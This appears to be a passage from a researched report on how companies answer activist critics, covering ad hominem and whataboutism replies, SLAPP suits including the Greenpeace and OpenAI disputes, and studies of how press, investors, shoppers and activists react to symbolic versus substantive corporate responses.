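Experiments suggest that attacking a scientist can damage a claim as much as attacking the evidence, and that alleging a conflict of interest can do as much damage as alleging fraud. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 students and, in a second experiment, 199 other adults read scientific claims. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both, and participants then rated their attitude to the claim. The findings make questions about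 funding an attractive tactic for companies, because almost every critic has a funder.

Participants had no particular reason to distrust whoever was attacking the scientist. A company facing an activist campaign, however, has an obvious interest in discrediting its critics, and an audience that notices this may discount the company's attack too.

Countercharges have been easiest to study in foreign policy, where governments often answer criticism by pointing to the critic's own record. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin, 2024) tested how Americans responded to invented disputes in which a foreign country answered American criticism this way. The replies reduced support for the American position and for sanctions. They worked better when they cited recent, similar misdeeds, and which country replied made little difference. If the same holds for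 companies, Altman's remark about Grok should have been more effective than his remark about Autopilot, because Grok is also a chatbot.

Chow and Levin also found that replies from the United States often failed to reduce the effect. Neither experiment shows what happens when news coverage focuses on the attack itself.

### When the attack spreads the charge

Answering an accusation can spread it, and suing over it can spread it much further, because a trial gives reporters a reason to return to the accusation for years. McDonald's sued over a leaflet that activists had handed out on the street. By 1996, supporters of the defendants, Steel and Morris, had put the leaflet and trial transcripts on a website, where people in other countries could read them.

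Writers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer in 2003 over an aerial picture that showed her house. Before the suit, people had downloaded the picture six times, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. In the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the site that hosted it.

OpenAI's subpoenas drew attention to their recipients and upset some of the company's own staff. Its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He thought OpenAI had a legitimate role in debates about regulation and that Elon Musk was "out to get us". But he warned against tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

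These cases are famous partly because the tactic backfired. When a threatening letter works, the critic quietly drops the subject, so the known cases make the tactic seem to fail more often than it does. Publicity also does little to make up for losing a lawsuit. Greenpeace's supporters around the world know about the Dakota Access case, but Greenpeace still faces a judgment it can't easily pay.

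### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

Lawyers call this kind of suit a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation. The plaintiff may not expect to win, because the cost and worry of defending the suit already punish the defendant. Most American states therefore have laws that let defendants end such cases early. In California, a defendant can ask the court to strike a claim that arises from speech on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show a reasonable chance of winning. Demands for evidence normally stop while the judge decides, and a plaintiff who fails pays the defendant's legal fees. North Dakota had no such law when Energy Transfer sued.

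The European Union adopted a directive on cross-border SLAPPs in 2024. It lets judges dismiss plainly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs. It also allows people and organisations based in the EU to seek compensation at home for abusive suits brought elsewhere. Greenpeace International, based in Amsterdam, became the first to invoke the directive when it sued Energy Transfer there shortly before the North Dakota trial.

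In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled four to one that part of this Dutch case was an attack on the jury's verdict. National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026) explains that Greenpeace International may still sue over matters the North Dakota courts did not decide, such as the dismissed federal lawsuit. In August Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota case lacked a legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict. Because the directive targets unfounded claims, the order takes away one of Greenpeace International's main arguments.

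Laws of this kind work best against hopeless claims. They would probably not have saved Steel and Morris, because some statements in the leaflet were false. Steel and Morris needed a lawyer. These laws also offer little to someone in Calvin's position. He was not a defendant, so he had no claim to strike out and could only object to the requests.

### When the accuser is wrong or self-interested

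Companies can fairly object that some critics spread falsehoods. The judge in London found that parts of the leaflet were untrue. In the litigation over Dakota Access, which began in 2017, a unanimous jury found that Greenpeace had published false statements about Energy Transfer, though the case may yet end in Greenpeace's favour. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the company denies its suit is a SLAPP. If companies could never sue, they would have no remedy against a critic who lied about them.

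Musk's criticisms call for caution. In September 2025 he revived a theory that a former OpenAI researcher was murdered, which Fortune (2025) called baseless. When an interviewer asked Altman about it, he stood by the official findings. Citing that record is a sensible way to warn people against taking Musk's next accusation on trust.

Musk also stands to gain if OpenAI suffers. He founded a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its mission as a non-profit. He sought Altman's removal and between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that it was too late "to gin up something to harm a competitor", Time (2026) reported.

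The jury rejected Musk's case in May after less than two hours of deliberation, but only because he had waited too long to sue. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Telling a rebuttal from an evasion

One way to test a reply is to imagine the same complaint coming from someone else. Suppose a mother whose son had died after long conversations with ChatGPT had written Musk's post. Altman could still have given her the first half of his answer, about the difficulty of protecting fragile users without restricting everyone else. She might have found it inadequate, but it would have been relevant to her son's case, whereas telling her about Tesla crashes would have been absurd.

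The remark about Grok is harder to classify. Musk was urging people to avoid one chatbot while selling another, and someone choosing between the two would want to know about the safety of both. The comparison is relevant to that choice, but it is an evasion when offered as an answer to whether ChatGPT had harmed people.

A critic's motives matter most when the charge depends on the critic's word. If Musk describes a private promise that Altman made to him years ago, his rivalry with Altman is a good reason to want a document or another witness. His motives matter much less when people without his interests say something similar. At the trial, two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness. WTOP News' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Musk's case as sour grapes. That description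 addresses neither the directors' concerns nor the possible harm to ChatGPT's users that state attorneys general were investigating, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

A self-interested critic can also identify a real fault but propose the wrong remedy. Even if OpenAI had broken its promises, removing its chief executive might have helped xAI more than it helped the public. OpenAI therefore had good reason to mention that Musk was a competitor when arguing about the remedy.

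The same remark would not answer the complaint in another of Musk's disputes with OpenAI, because that complaint is partly about their rivalry. Two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots, and claim that OpenAI shut them out as competitors. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

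## How the public, the press and investors receive these replies

A company's reply reaches reporters, investors, customers and the general public at about the same time, whether it explains the company's actions, attacks its critics or publicises good deeds. Researchers measure each audience's reaction separately, using the tone of news coverage, share prices, surveys and sales. In most of their results, replies that address the harm do better than unrelated good deeds, but the reactions are usually small. Few of the studies cover activist campaigns, so much of the evidence comes from product recalls, everyday announcements and experiments.

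### Reporters and the toy recalls

*Managing the Message* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2012) studied how the press treats different replies to toy recalls, where hardly anyone disputes that something was wrong with the product. It compared quarterly news coverage of each of 45 listed American toy companies from 1998 to 2007 with the company's press releases, more than 5,500 in all. Almost half of the companies recalled toys in that time. The recalls involved 56 million toys and thousands of reported injuries or incidents, according to *Corporate wrongdoers should stick to the facts in post-crisis message* (2012).

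Zavyalova and colleagues distinguish technical actions, which address the fault, from ceremonial ones, which improve the company's image without addressing the fault. For example, if a company had sold toy trains with lead in the paint, starting to test its paint would be a technical action, and giving toys to a children's hospital would be a ceremonial one.

Companies with more wrongdoing received less favourable coverage, but the decline was smaller when their competitors were in trouble too, perhaps because reporters then spread the blame. Which reply helped depended on whether the company was at fault. Based on the study, Reuters Events' *Toy stories, how diversity improves businesses and the cradle-to-cradle approach* advises a guilty company to take technical action, because a ceremonial reply makes the public more sceptical. It advises an innocent company in the same industry to reply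 ceremonially, for example with a gift to a hospital, which gives reporters something else to write about. If the innocent company announces new paint tests instead, readers may connect it with a scandal it had no part in.

The boycotted companies that McDonnell and King studied mostly sent out ceremonial releases. If reporters regard a boycotted company as guilty, those releases may have done more harm than good. But boycotts often target practices that many readers see nothing wrong with, and a company boycotted over such a practice may be more like the innocent toy maker.

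The toy companies also chose their own replies, so some of the apparent benefit of technical action may come from differences between the companies. A company with a minor fault can fix it quickly, and would probably have had more favorable coverage anyway.

### Investors and the general public

*Wall Street vs. Main Street* (Lamin and Zaheer, 2012) compares investors with the general public. It covers all 126 distinct accusations of foreign sweatshop use made against American companies between 1990 and 2002, and sorts the companies' replies into denial, defiance, decoupling and accommodation. Denial and defiance made it harder for companies to recover legitimacy. The two audiences differed over decoupling. *Gender Inequality, Social Movement, and Company Actions* (Fairchild, Hawn and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to separate moralities, with the public valuing fairness and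 investors putting profit first.

If a shirt company answers a sweatshop accusation by publishing a code of conduct it doesn't plan to enforce, an investor may be relieved, because the code costs almost nothing and might quiet the critics. A shopper who is upset about the workers' pay has no such reason to be pleased, since that pay hasn't changed.

Fairchild and colleagues expected they might find a similar split over gender inequality. They identified 632 actions on the subject by 424 American companies between January 2015 and June 2020, a period that includes the rise of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment in October 2017. Nine coders judged whether each action was symbolic, such as a public statement or advertising campaign, or substantive, such as a large-scale revision of pay practices. They also judged whether the company had acted on its own initiative or in response to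 a trigger such as a lawsuit or allegation.

Investors and the public turned out to agree. Both reacted badly to symbolic actions that followed a trigger.

| Audience | What the researchers measured | Change | Probability of a change this large by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Share price relative to the market, over two days | −0.22% | About 9% |
| Social media users | Positive posts minus negative posts, as a percentage of all posts | −5.8 points | Under 1% |
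| Consumers | Average rating of the company's brands, from −100 to +100 | −0.45 points | Under 10% |

Only the social media result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even that is open to doubt. Fairchild and colleagues dated each action by the first news article about it, and some of those articles were mainly about an allegation. If an article mentioned no reply, the coders treated the company's implied failure to respond as its action. On such days, people may have been reacting only to the allegation. The researchers also searched for posts that mentioned the company near words such as "assault" and "abuse", and such posts are likely to be negative whatever the company does.

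The results for substantive actions are more puzzling, because no audience rewarded companies for them. About 80% of the actions in the share-price analysis were symbolic, so a modest benefit from the substantive ones could easily have gone unnoticed. Outsiders may also struggle to recognise a real change in how a company sets pay, as Fairchild and colleagues suggest when they say that employees might react differently.

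They argue that the public turned against symbolic replies only after #MeToo spread. Their survey results fit this, but social media reactions were about the same size before and after October 2017. The later reactions were easier to detect, partly because companies took roughly twice as many actions after that date.

### Shoppers

#### Buying the milk but disliking the company

People may forgive a company enough to buy from it but still think less of it. In an online experiment, 201 people who regularly bought milk named their usual brand. Most then saw a mock website on which a well-known environmental group accused the brand's producer of using cattle feed that contributed to rainforest destruction. Some saw only this accusation, while the others also read a news item in which the producer either agreed to the group's demand, offered to discuss it, hit back or declined to comment. A control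 group saw neither the accusation nor a reply.

Participants were not detectably less willing than the control group to buy the milk when the producer agreed to the activists' demands or offered to talk. They were less willing when it hit back or declined to comment, and when they saw only the accusation. But every group that saw the accusation had a lower opinion of the producer than the control group did, even when the producer had agreed to the demands.

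One explanation is that shoppers remember what the company did even after a concession removes their reason to stop buying. They can accept that the feed no longer harms the rainforest and still blame the producer because it once did. This also supports McDonnell and King's point that conceding shows the public that the activists were right.

Declining to comment gave participants a worse opinion of the producer than the accusation alone did. A company that plans to wait out a campaign can't always avoid this, because a reporter who calls and gets no answer will usually say so in the article.

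Each of the six groups had only about 33 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate fall in willingness to buy. It also measured what participants said they would buy, not their actual purchases.

#### What happened to sales

Nickerson, Lowe and colleagues (2021) used data on actual purchases in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Brand Sales*. They studied 80 social or environmental initiatives that companies announced between 2002 and 2011 for 55 brands of everyday goods such as cereal and tissues. For each initiative, they compared the brand's weekly sales in the year before and the year after the announcement with those of competing brands that had announced nothing.

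The researchers sorted the initiatives by their relation to the harm the brand did. A corrective initiative changes the product or the way the company operates. A compensating one addresses the harm without changing either, usually through a gift. A goodwill initiative supports a cause that has nothing to do with the harm. They also ran three experiments in which 507 people rated how likely they were to buy a brand before and after reading about one of its initiatives.

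| Type | What a bottled-water brand might do | Initiatives studied | Change in sales | Change in likelihood of buying, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Use less plastic in its bottles | 27 | +1.0% | +0.87 |
| Compensating | Give money to recycling programmes | 19 | +3.05% | +0.58 |
| Goodwill | Give money to literacy programmes | 34 | −3.45% | +0.28 |

The sales figures are the immediate effects. In the researchers' model, about a third of any change in sales carries over into the next week, so a lasting effect grows to about 1.5 times its initial size (1/(1 − 0.33)). The long-run changes are therefore roughly +1.5%, +4.6% and −5.2%.

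Nickerson and colleagues conclude that consumers approve most of brands that reduce their own harm. The experiments support this, but in the sales data compensating initiatives did three times as well as corrective ones. A gift to a recycling programme may be easier to advertise than a slightly thinner bottle. Corrective initiatives on the environment did better than those on social issues, which suggests that results vary a good deal around the average.

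The fall in sales after goodwill initiatives is hard to explain, because in the experiments, reading about one made people slightly more likely to buy. Nickerson and colleagues suggest that philanthropy may take money away from things that sell the product, such as discounts and shop displays, but their model already accounts for changes in prices, displays and advertising. Companies might also turn to philanthropy when they already expect sales to fall. The researchers tried to correct for how companies choose their initiatives, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. It is safer to conclude that goodwill initiatives did not increase sales than that they reduced them by 3%.

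These brands may not have been facing activist criticism at the time. An activist campaign would make more shoppers aware of the harm, which could make a gift to an unrelated cause look worse.

### How audiences judge a company's motives

Nickerson and colleagues also asked participants how sincere each brand seemed. Corrective initiatives seemed the most sincere and goodwill initiatives the least, and these impressions partly explained which brands people wanted to buy. People outside a company can't observe its motives, so they have to infer them. The research points to three clues they use: when the company acted, how it behaved in the past, and whether its reply relates to the complaint.

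#### Timing

An announcement is evidence of commitment only if a committed company is more likely to make it than an uncommitted one. Suppose half of all companies care about equal pay. In an ordinary year, 40% of those that care announce a programme on it, and so do 10% of those that don't. Someone who hears such an announcement should think there is an 80% chance that the company cares:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

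After a public accusation, nearly every company has a reason to announce something. If 90% of the companies that care about the issue do so, and 80% of those that don't, an announcement raises the chance that a company cares from 50% to only 53%. These figures are invented, but they show why people might ignore a programme announced a week after a lawsuit, even if the same programme would have impressed them a year earlier.

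They don't explain why people would think *less* of the company, as they apparently did in Fairchild and colleagues' study. Perhaps a statement disappoints people who were hoping for a change of policy, because it suggests the company has decided to do nothing more. Or the accusation may have lowered people's opinion of the company, and the statement may have made no difference.

#### The company's record

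After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, many chief executives made statements supporting the Black Lives Matter movement. In *When CEOs Speak Up, CSR Makes the Difference* (*Journal of Management Studies*), Lambert Zixin Li and Sarah Soule describe two studies that tested whether a company's record affected how people received such statements.

The first study used 525 real statements from Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, and from B Corps, which an outside body has certified as socially responsible. Each of 1,050 Americans read one statement and rated the company. B Corps received higher ratings for reputation than Fortune 500 companies. Conservative participants rated the Fortune 500 companies less favourably, but ratings of B Corps depended less on the reader's politics.

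The difference could have other causes, since B Corps are mostly much smaller than Fortune 500 companies and people may like small businesses more. To test this, Li and Soule ran an experiment with an invented supermarket chain. They randomly assigned 600 people to read about a statement supporting Black Lives Matter, a donation to a children's health charity, both, or an announcement about dividends. The chain's reputation was highest among people who read about both the statement and the donation. Among people who disagreed with the statement, those who read only about the statement thought less of the chain, but this effect was not detectable in those who also read about the donation.

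These results support the idea that people use a company's other behaviour to judge its words. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Kate Odziemkowska, a management scholar who was not involved in the research, as saying that people value authenticity whatever their politics. But participants read about only one donation, and at the same time as the statement, whereas a real company would depend on people remembering what it had done in previous years.

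The results also complicate the conclusion about timing. The chief executives were responding to public pressure with words, and their companies' reputations still improved on average. This is probably because protesters were not accusing most of these companies of anything in particular, whereas the companies in Fairchild and colleagues' study were often responding to allegations against them.

This seems to conflict with Nickerson and colleagues' finding that corrective and compensating initiatives raised sales less for brands with a good reputation. However, they measured how much an action changed people's behaviour, and shoppers already expect good conduct from a brand they consider responsible. A company with a bad reputation gives shoppers a reason to change their minds when it cuts its plastic use, but it can't expect much credit for a statement, because anyone can make one. The researchers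 also measured reputation by counting a brand's appearances in an archive of responsibility news, which may reflect how much publicity the brand sought rather than how well it behaved.

#### Fit with the complaint

The clearest evidence that fit matters comes from comparing the compensating and goodwill initiatives. Both usually consist of giving something away, and neither changes how the company operates. They differ mainly in whether the gift relates to the harm, yet sales rose by 3.05% after compensating initiatives and fell by 3.45% after goodwill ones. Even if part of that gap has another cause, it is large for two such similar acts.

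Nickerson and colleagues give the example of Coca-Cola, which campaigners had named the world's worst plastic polluter three years running. The company celebrated awarding more than $73 million in college scholarships over 25 years, but the researchers think progress on plastic would have appealed more to its customers. Similarly, when Coca-Cola had earlier tested possible initiatives on focus groups, participants preferred a plan to use less water to one that supported women's economic empowerment.

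By this standard, StarKist's grant for dolphin research was a better choice than the announcements McDonnell and King counted, in which companies avoided the subject of the complaint.

Li and Soule's experiment is a partial exception. The chain's donation to a children's hospital made its statement on racial justice more believable, even though the two causes have no obvious connection. But the chain was not under attack, so it had no complaint to avoid. Such a donation may show good character in that situation but look evasive if the company is facing an accusation.

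A reply that fits the complaint also reminds people of it, which was the danger for the innocent toy company. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such a reply still helps when few people have heard the accusation.

### Why audiences differ

Investors mainly want to know what a dispute will cost the company. They prefer a cheap gesture that ends the campaign to a reform that would cost more than the campaign could, however much the reform would help the people affected. The public doesn't share the company's costs, so it can judge the reply by whether it is fair.

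This difference matters less when conduct that the public condemns is also expensive for the company. In the year after #MeToo spread, at least 200 prominent men lost their jobs after allegations of sexual harassment, and companies such as the casino operator Wynn suffered badly. Even an investor who cared only about profit would have wanted a company to take such an allegation seriously. Low wages at a foreign supplier, in contrast, may help keep profits up. This could explain why investors and the public agreed about gender inequality but had disagreed about sweatshops. Fairchild and colleagues prefer the explanation that almost everyone has a woman who matters to them.

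Investors also try to predict what customers will do. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* reports that after chief executives spoke out on social issues, visits to their companies' stores rose by 3% in Democratic counties and did not fall significantly in Republican ones. The companies' value rose by 0.12%. In Li and Soule's research, people who disagreed with a statement thought less of the company, but judging by the store visits, few such people seem to stop shopping there. A company can therefore lose the respect of part of the public and still keep its investors, as long as sales hold up.

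When one audience seems satisfied with a company's reply and another doesn't, the difference may come partly from how researchers measure their reactions. A two-day change in share price reflects investors' quick estimate of future profits, while a year of sales reflects customers' habits, which change slowly. People who post about a company on social media have stronger feelings than most of its customers.

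This research mostly leaves out employees, who may be one reason companies keep announcing good deeds that don't impress shoppers. Nickerson and colleagues suggest that goodwill initiatives could make staff more productive or more likely to stay. But they also cite research in which employees responded badly when their company gave cash to a charity, so staff may not be easier to impress than shoppers.

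## Whether symbolic replies deter further campaigns

Activists read companies' announcements and may consider them when choosing their next target. A company that publicises its good works during one boycott may therefore hope to avoid another. In the main study of this question, however, activists were more likely to boycott companies that had announced more good deeds. That result is hard to interpret, because a company that expects an attack has a reason to make such announcements. Studies of more lasting replies, such as a board committee or a partnership with an activist group, have found some signs of better relations afterwards.

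### Shield or target

Good deeds might protect a company because activists have little time and money and may prefer a target that nobody will defend. If a clothing company has funded schools for years, a campaigner who attacks it could look unfair, and reporters might be slower to believe the charge.

Symbolic replies might also make a company a better target. A company that calls itself a friend of the environment has given activists a promise to hold it to, and hypocrisy makes a better news story than ordinary pollution. An AI developer that advertises its caution, as Anthropic does, runs the same risk. A symbolic reply also shows that the company cares about its image, so activists may expect it to give in sooner.

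Even if managers believe that their record of social responsibility claims protects them, that is not evidence that it deters activists. McDonnell and King proposed such a belief to explain buffering, the weaker response to boycotts among admired companies with many past claims. But activists had already boycotted every company in that analysis, so the companies' records had not prevented those boycotts. The comparison with matched companies can't show whether claims deter activists either, because the researchers chose companies that had made about as many claims as the targets.

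### Boycotts of companies with a good image

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, tested the two predictions on boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005, the same period as the study of press releases. They called the protective effect a reputational halo and the opposite effect a reputational liability. They measured good deeds by counting the announcements a company had made in the six months before a boycott.

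King and McDonnell found that companies that made more announcements about social responsibility were more likely to face a boycott, as were companies with better reputations. They argue that a responsible image raises expectations, which makes misconduct more noticeable and more damaging. They also think activists choose reputable companies to get more attention for their cause.

Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an early version of the paper for Jotwell, an online journal of scholarly reviews, was not surprised by the result for reputation, since activists were already known to prefer famous targets. The result for announcements troubled her more, because it seemed to mean that activists press responsible companies to do even better and leave irresponsible ones alone. She acknowledged that announcements might instead be a poor guide to how a company behaves, and that activists might see through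 them. In that case activists may be choosing their targets sensibly, but the announcements still don't deter them.

### Companies that see an attack coming

Even if announcements did deter activists, the companies making them could face more boycotts than the rest. Suppose activists watch 100 clothing companies more closely than 100 furniture companies, so most of the clothing companies publicise their good deeds and few of the furniture companies do. Most of the companies making announcements would then be ones that were already more likely to be boycotted.

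| Invented example | Announced good deeds | Announced nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 20 of 80 boycotted (25%) | 7 of 20 boycotted (35%) |
| Furniture | 1 of 20 boycotted (5%) | 8 of 80 boycotted (10%) |
| Both industries | 21 of 100 boycotted (21%) | 15 of 100 boycotted (15%) |

Within each industry, the companies that announced good deeds faced fewer boycotts. Across both industries they faced more, because most of them make clothes.

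A researcher can correct for this by comparing companies in the same industry. It is much harder to correct for private threats. Activists may send a company a threatening letter before they campaign publicly, and the company may start announcing good deeds within weeks. If a boycott follows, those announcements fall within the six months that King and McDonnell examined, and they look like a cause of the boycott even though they were a reply to the letter.

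The opposite error is also possible. If companies that announce good deeds also behave better, activists have less to complain about, and the announcements will seem to have deterred campaigns that the better conduct prevented.

There is some evidence that companies act before activists target them. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, argue that managers judge their own risk by watching attacks on other companies in their industry. When Greenpeace demonstrated against single-use plastic packaging at Nestlé's annual meeting in 2019, for example, other food companies had reason to worry. Amer and Bonardi think that a company can protect itself by improving its environmental record but can also become a more attractive target, and that which effect is stronger depends on how it compares with its competitors. They predicted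 that only companies in the middle of their industry's range of environmental performance would respond to attacks on others by improving, and data on the 350 largest British companies supported this.

That research covers environmental performance, not announcements. But if some companies take costly steps before anyone attacks them, some probably also issue press releases in advance.

### Reports, committees and openness to shareholders

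A press release commits a company to very little. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015), McDonnell, King and Soule studied two more lasting replies: publishing a social responsibility report and setting up a board committee to oversee social or environmental issues. They followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Such committees have become common. McDonnell wrote in a summary for the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that about a third of Fortune 500 companies had one.

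The researchers first asked whether activism led companies to adopt these devices. They counted the boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues that each company faced in a year, then estimated how that number affected the company's odds of publishing its first report or creating a committee the next year. The table below gives each coefficient on a logarithmic scale, as in the study of press releases, with its standard error in brackets, and also as a change in the odds.

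| One more in the previous year | First report | Change in odds | New committee | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge of either kind | 0.151 (0.080) | +16% | 0.235 (0.107) | +26% |
| Boycott | −0.095 (0.254) | −9% | 0.502 (0.215) | +65% |
| Shareholder proposal | 0.193 (0.088) | +21% | 0.169 (0.115) | +18% |

Boycotts predicted committees but not reports, while proposals clearly predicted only reports. McDonnell and colleagues had not expected this difference. They suggest that a boycott threatens a company's reputation, so the company wants a committee that can talk to critics, whereas proposals make investors nervous, and a report gives them information. The evidence linking boycotts to committees is not very strong, because the boycott coefficient was only 1.7 times its standard error when the researchers estimated both kinds of adoption together.

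Few of the reports were direct concessions. Investors filed 194 proposals asking for a report or a more detailed one, but only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request.

#### Measuring openness

The researchers then asked whether companies with these devices became more open to activists. They measured openness by whether a company agreed to a shareholder proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or tried to keep it off the ballot. In 2003 Gillette agreed to a proposal about environmental risk, and the investors withdrew it. General Electric let shareholders vote on an environmental proposal in 1998, although the rules would have allowed it to object. In 2001 the Mead Corporation won permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to keep a proposal off the ballot.

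Let P be the number of proposals a company agrees to in a year, N the number it tries to exclude, and V the total it receives. Its openness score is

(P² − PN) / V² if P is larger than N,

(PN − N²) / V² if N is larger than P,

and zero if they are equal. A company that receives four proposals, agrees to two, allows a vote on one and tries to exclude one scores (4 − 2)/16 = 0.125. It would score 1 if it agreed to all four and −1 if it tried to exclude them all. In a year without proposals, a company kept its most recent score.

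McDonnell and colleagues paired each company that adopted a report or committee with one that was about as likely to adopt it that year but did not. They compared how openness changed from the year before adoption to the year after, another use of difference-in-differences.

| Device adopted | Pairs | Change at matched companies | Difference between the groups | Implied change at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
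| Report | 77 | −0.166 | +0.232 | +0.066 |
| Committee | 44 | −0.126 | +0.261 | +0.135 |
| Either | 121 | −0.147 | +0.232 | +0.085 |

The difference of 0.232 is about half a standard deviation, and differences of 0.15 to 0.23 remained two to four years after adoption. The last column is the sum of the two before it. The adopters became only slightly more open, and nearly two-thirds of the overall gap arose because the matched companies became less open. The devices may therefore have done more to keep companies from becoming less open to activists than to make them more open. This reading assumes that the adopters would otherwise have become less open too.

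Something else could have caused both changes. For example, a new chief executive who sympathised with activists might set up a committee and also agree to more proposals. McDonnell and colleagues used an outside agency's ratings of social performance to check whether adopters had simply become more responsible, and found no significant improvement compared with the matched companies. That supports their explanation, but it also means that adopters became more open without measurably improving their conduct.

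Being open to proposals also requires fairly little of a company. Of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest American companies between 2006 and 2014, only four won a majority, and directors can almost always ignore the result. Agreeing to a proposal requires more than allowing a vote on it, but many proposals asked only for more disclosure.

### How Nike became more open

Nike is McDonnell and colleagues' main example. From the 1970s to the 1990s, activists accused the company of using sweatshop labour, and it refused to change. Todd McKean, its director of compliance, later described its early attitude as "we don't own the factories." Many other clothing companies relied on sweatshops, but Amer and Bonardi note that activists chose Nike because it led the industry.

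In the late 1990s, students protested at more than 40 universities that had contracts with Nike. The company adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and carried out more than 600 audits over the next five years. In 2001, while a critic was suing it over its statements about working conditions, it published its first annual responsibility report and created a board committee with four independent directors. It later worked with Greenpeace and, by 2015, had agreed to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had filed in twenty years.

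Activism against Nike had not declined before the company changed its approach, which is consistent with pressure having caused the change. But Nike began its twenty years of agreeing to proposals several years before it set up the committee, so the committee can't be the only reason for its openness. We also can't tell from the number of audits whether factory conditions improved.

### Whether openness invites more demands

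Agreeing to activists' requests may encourage them to make more. McDonnell and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote, because other observers had reported that companies were trying to exclude a growing share of shareholder proposals. They suggest that companies that had become more open may have drawn so many new proposals that they became less open again. They did not test this explanation.

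*Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists prefer to target very open or very hostile companies rather than neutral ones. An open company may give them what they ask for, while a hostile one makes a good villain. Averages from the 2015 study show a similar pattern.

| How the company had answered proposals | Boycotts a year | Proposals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly hostile | 0.22 | 1.46 |
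| Neutral | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Mostly open | 0.08 | 0.63 |

These averages are weak evidence that a company's attitude attracts or repels activists. The hostile companies were also the largest and had the most press coverage, and the neutral ones were the smallest and had the least. The neutral group seems to include companies that had never received a proposal and so had no chance to be open or hostile.

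### Working with an activist group

In 1990 McDonald's began working with the Environmental Defense Fund to reduce waste from its restaurants. Odziemkowska reports in *Friend or foe* that the project eliminated 30% of it. Unlike a press release, a partnership needs the agreement of someone outside the company who knows the subject and can withdraw.

Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, studied 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies to see whether such partnerships reduce attacks from other groups as well as from the partner. After some partnerships, companies faced fewer protests, boycotts, lawsuits and other attacks. It helped if the partner was well connected to other groups and had reason to speak well of the company. It also helped if the partner was known for confronting companies and mobilising ordinary supporters. Criticism from other sources, including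 the media, declined too.

The partner's reputation probably explains much of this. If a group famous for blockading factories agrees to work with a company, other activists may conclude that the company is serious, because the group would lose their respect if it had been fooled. If the company announced the same project alone, no one else's reputation would be at risk.

For the same reason, a company under attack can't always find a partner. In an earlier study of 118 environmental groups and 500 companies over 25 years, Odziemkowska argued that attacks lead to partnerships only if the wider movement accepts such partnerships and the company has a reputation for keeping its commitments. According to the Academy of Management's *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*, her findings support the view that companies use partnerships to quiet their critics.

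Companies can also join activist campaigns against others. According to strategy+business, Nike and Harley-Davidson joined a boycott of leather from deforested parts of the Amazon in 2009. Supporting a campaign against its suppliers' practices may be cheaper for a company than changing its own, so activists have less reason to treat such support as proof of commitment.

### Separating deterrence from selection

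*Ripple effects* also shows one way to handle the inference problem. Companies under attack may be especially eager to find a partner, so simply comparing companies with and without partners could make partnerships look useless or even harmful. Odziemkowska and McDonnell therefore used differences in companies' and activists' willingness to collaborate that were not caused by the attacks.

To study announcements the same way, researchers would need something that changes how much a company announces without otherwise affecting its chance of facing a campaign. For instance, a law might require responsibility reports only from companies with more than 500 employees. Without the law, activists should be about equally likely to target companies with 490 and 510 employees, so if the larger companies faced fewer campaigns over the following years, the reports would be the likely reason. However,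 a legally required report may impress activists less than a voluntary one.

Researchers could also ask campaign organisers which of several invented companies they would target. The companies would all have the same bad practice, but the number of good deeds each had announced would vary at random. A company's fear of attack could not distort the result, because the researchers would assign the announcements. The organisers might still choose differently when their own money and volunteers were at stake.

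Studies of real campaigns would also improve if researchers tracked each campaign from the activists' first contact with the company instead of from the first newspaper report of a boycott. They could then separate announcements the company made before the demand from those it made in response. They would also find campaigns that activists dropped or settled in private, which newspaper samples omit. If good deeds do deter activists, much of the effect would be in those missing campaigns.

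## Legal liability for misleading claims of responsibility

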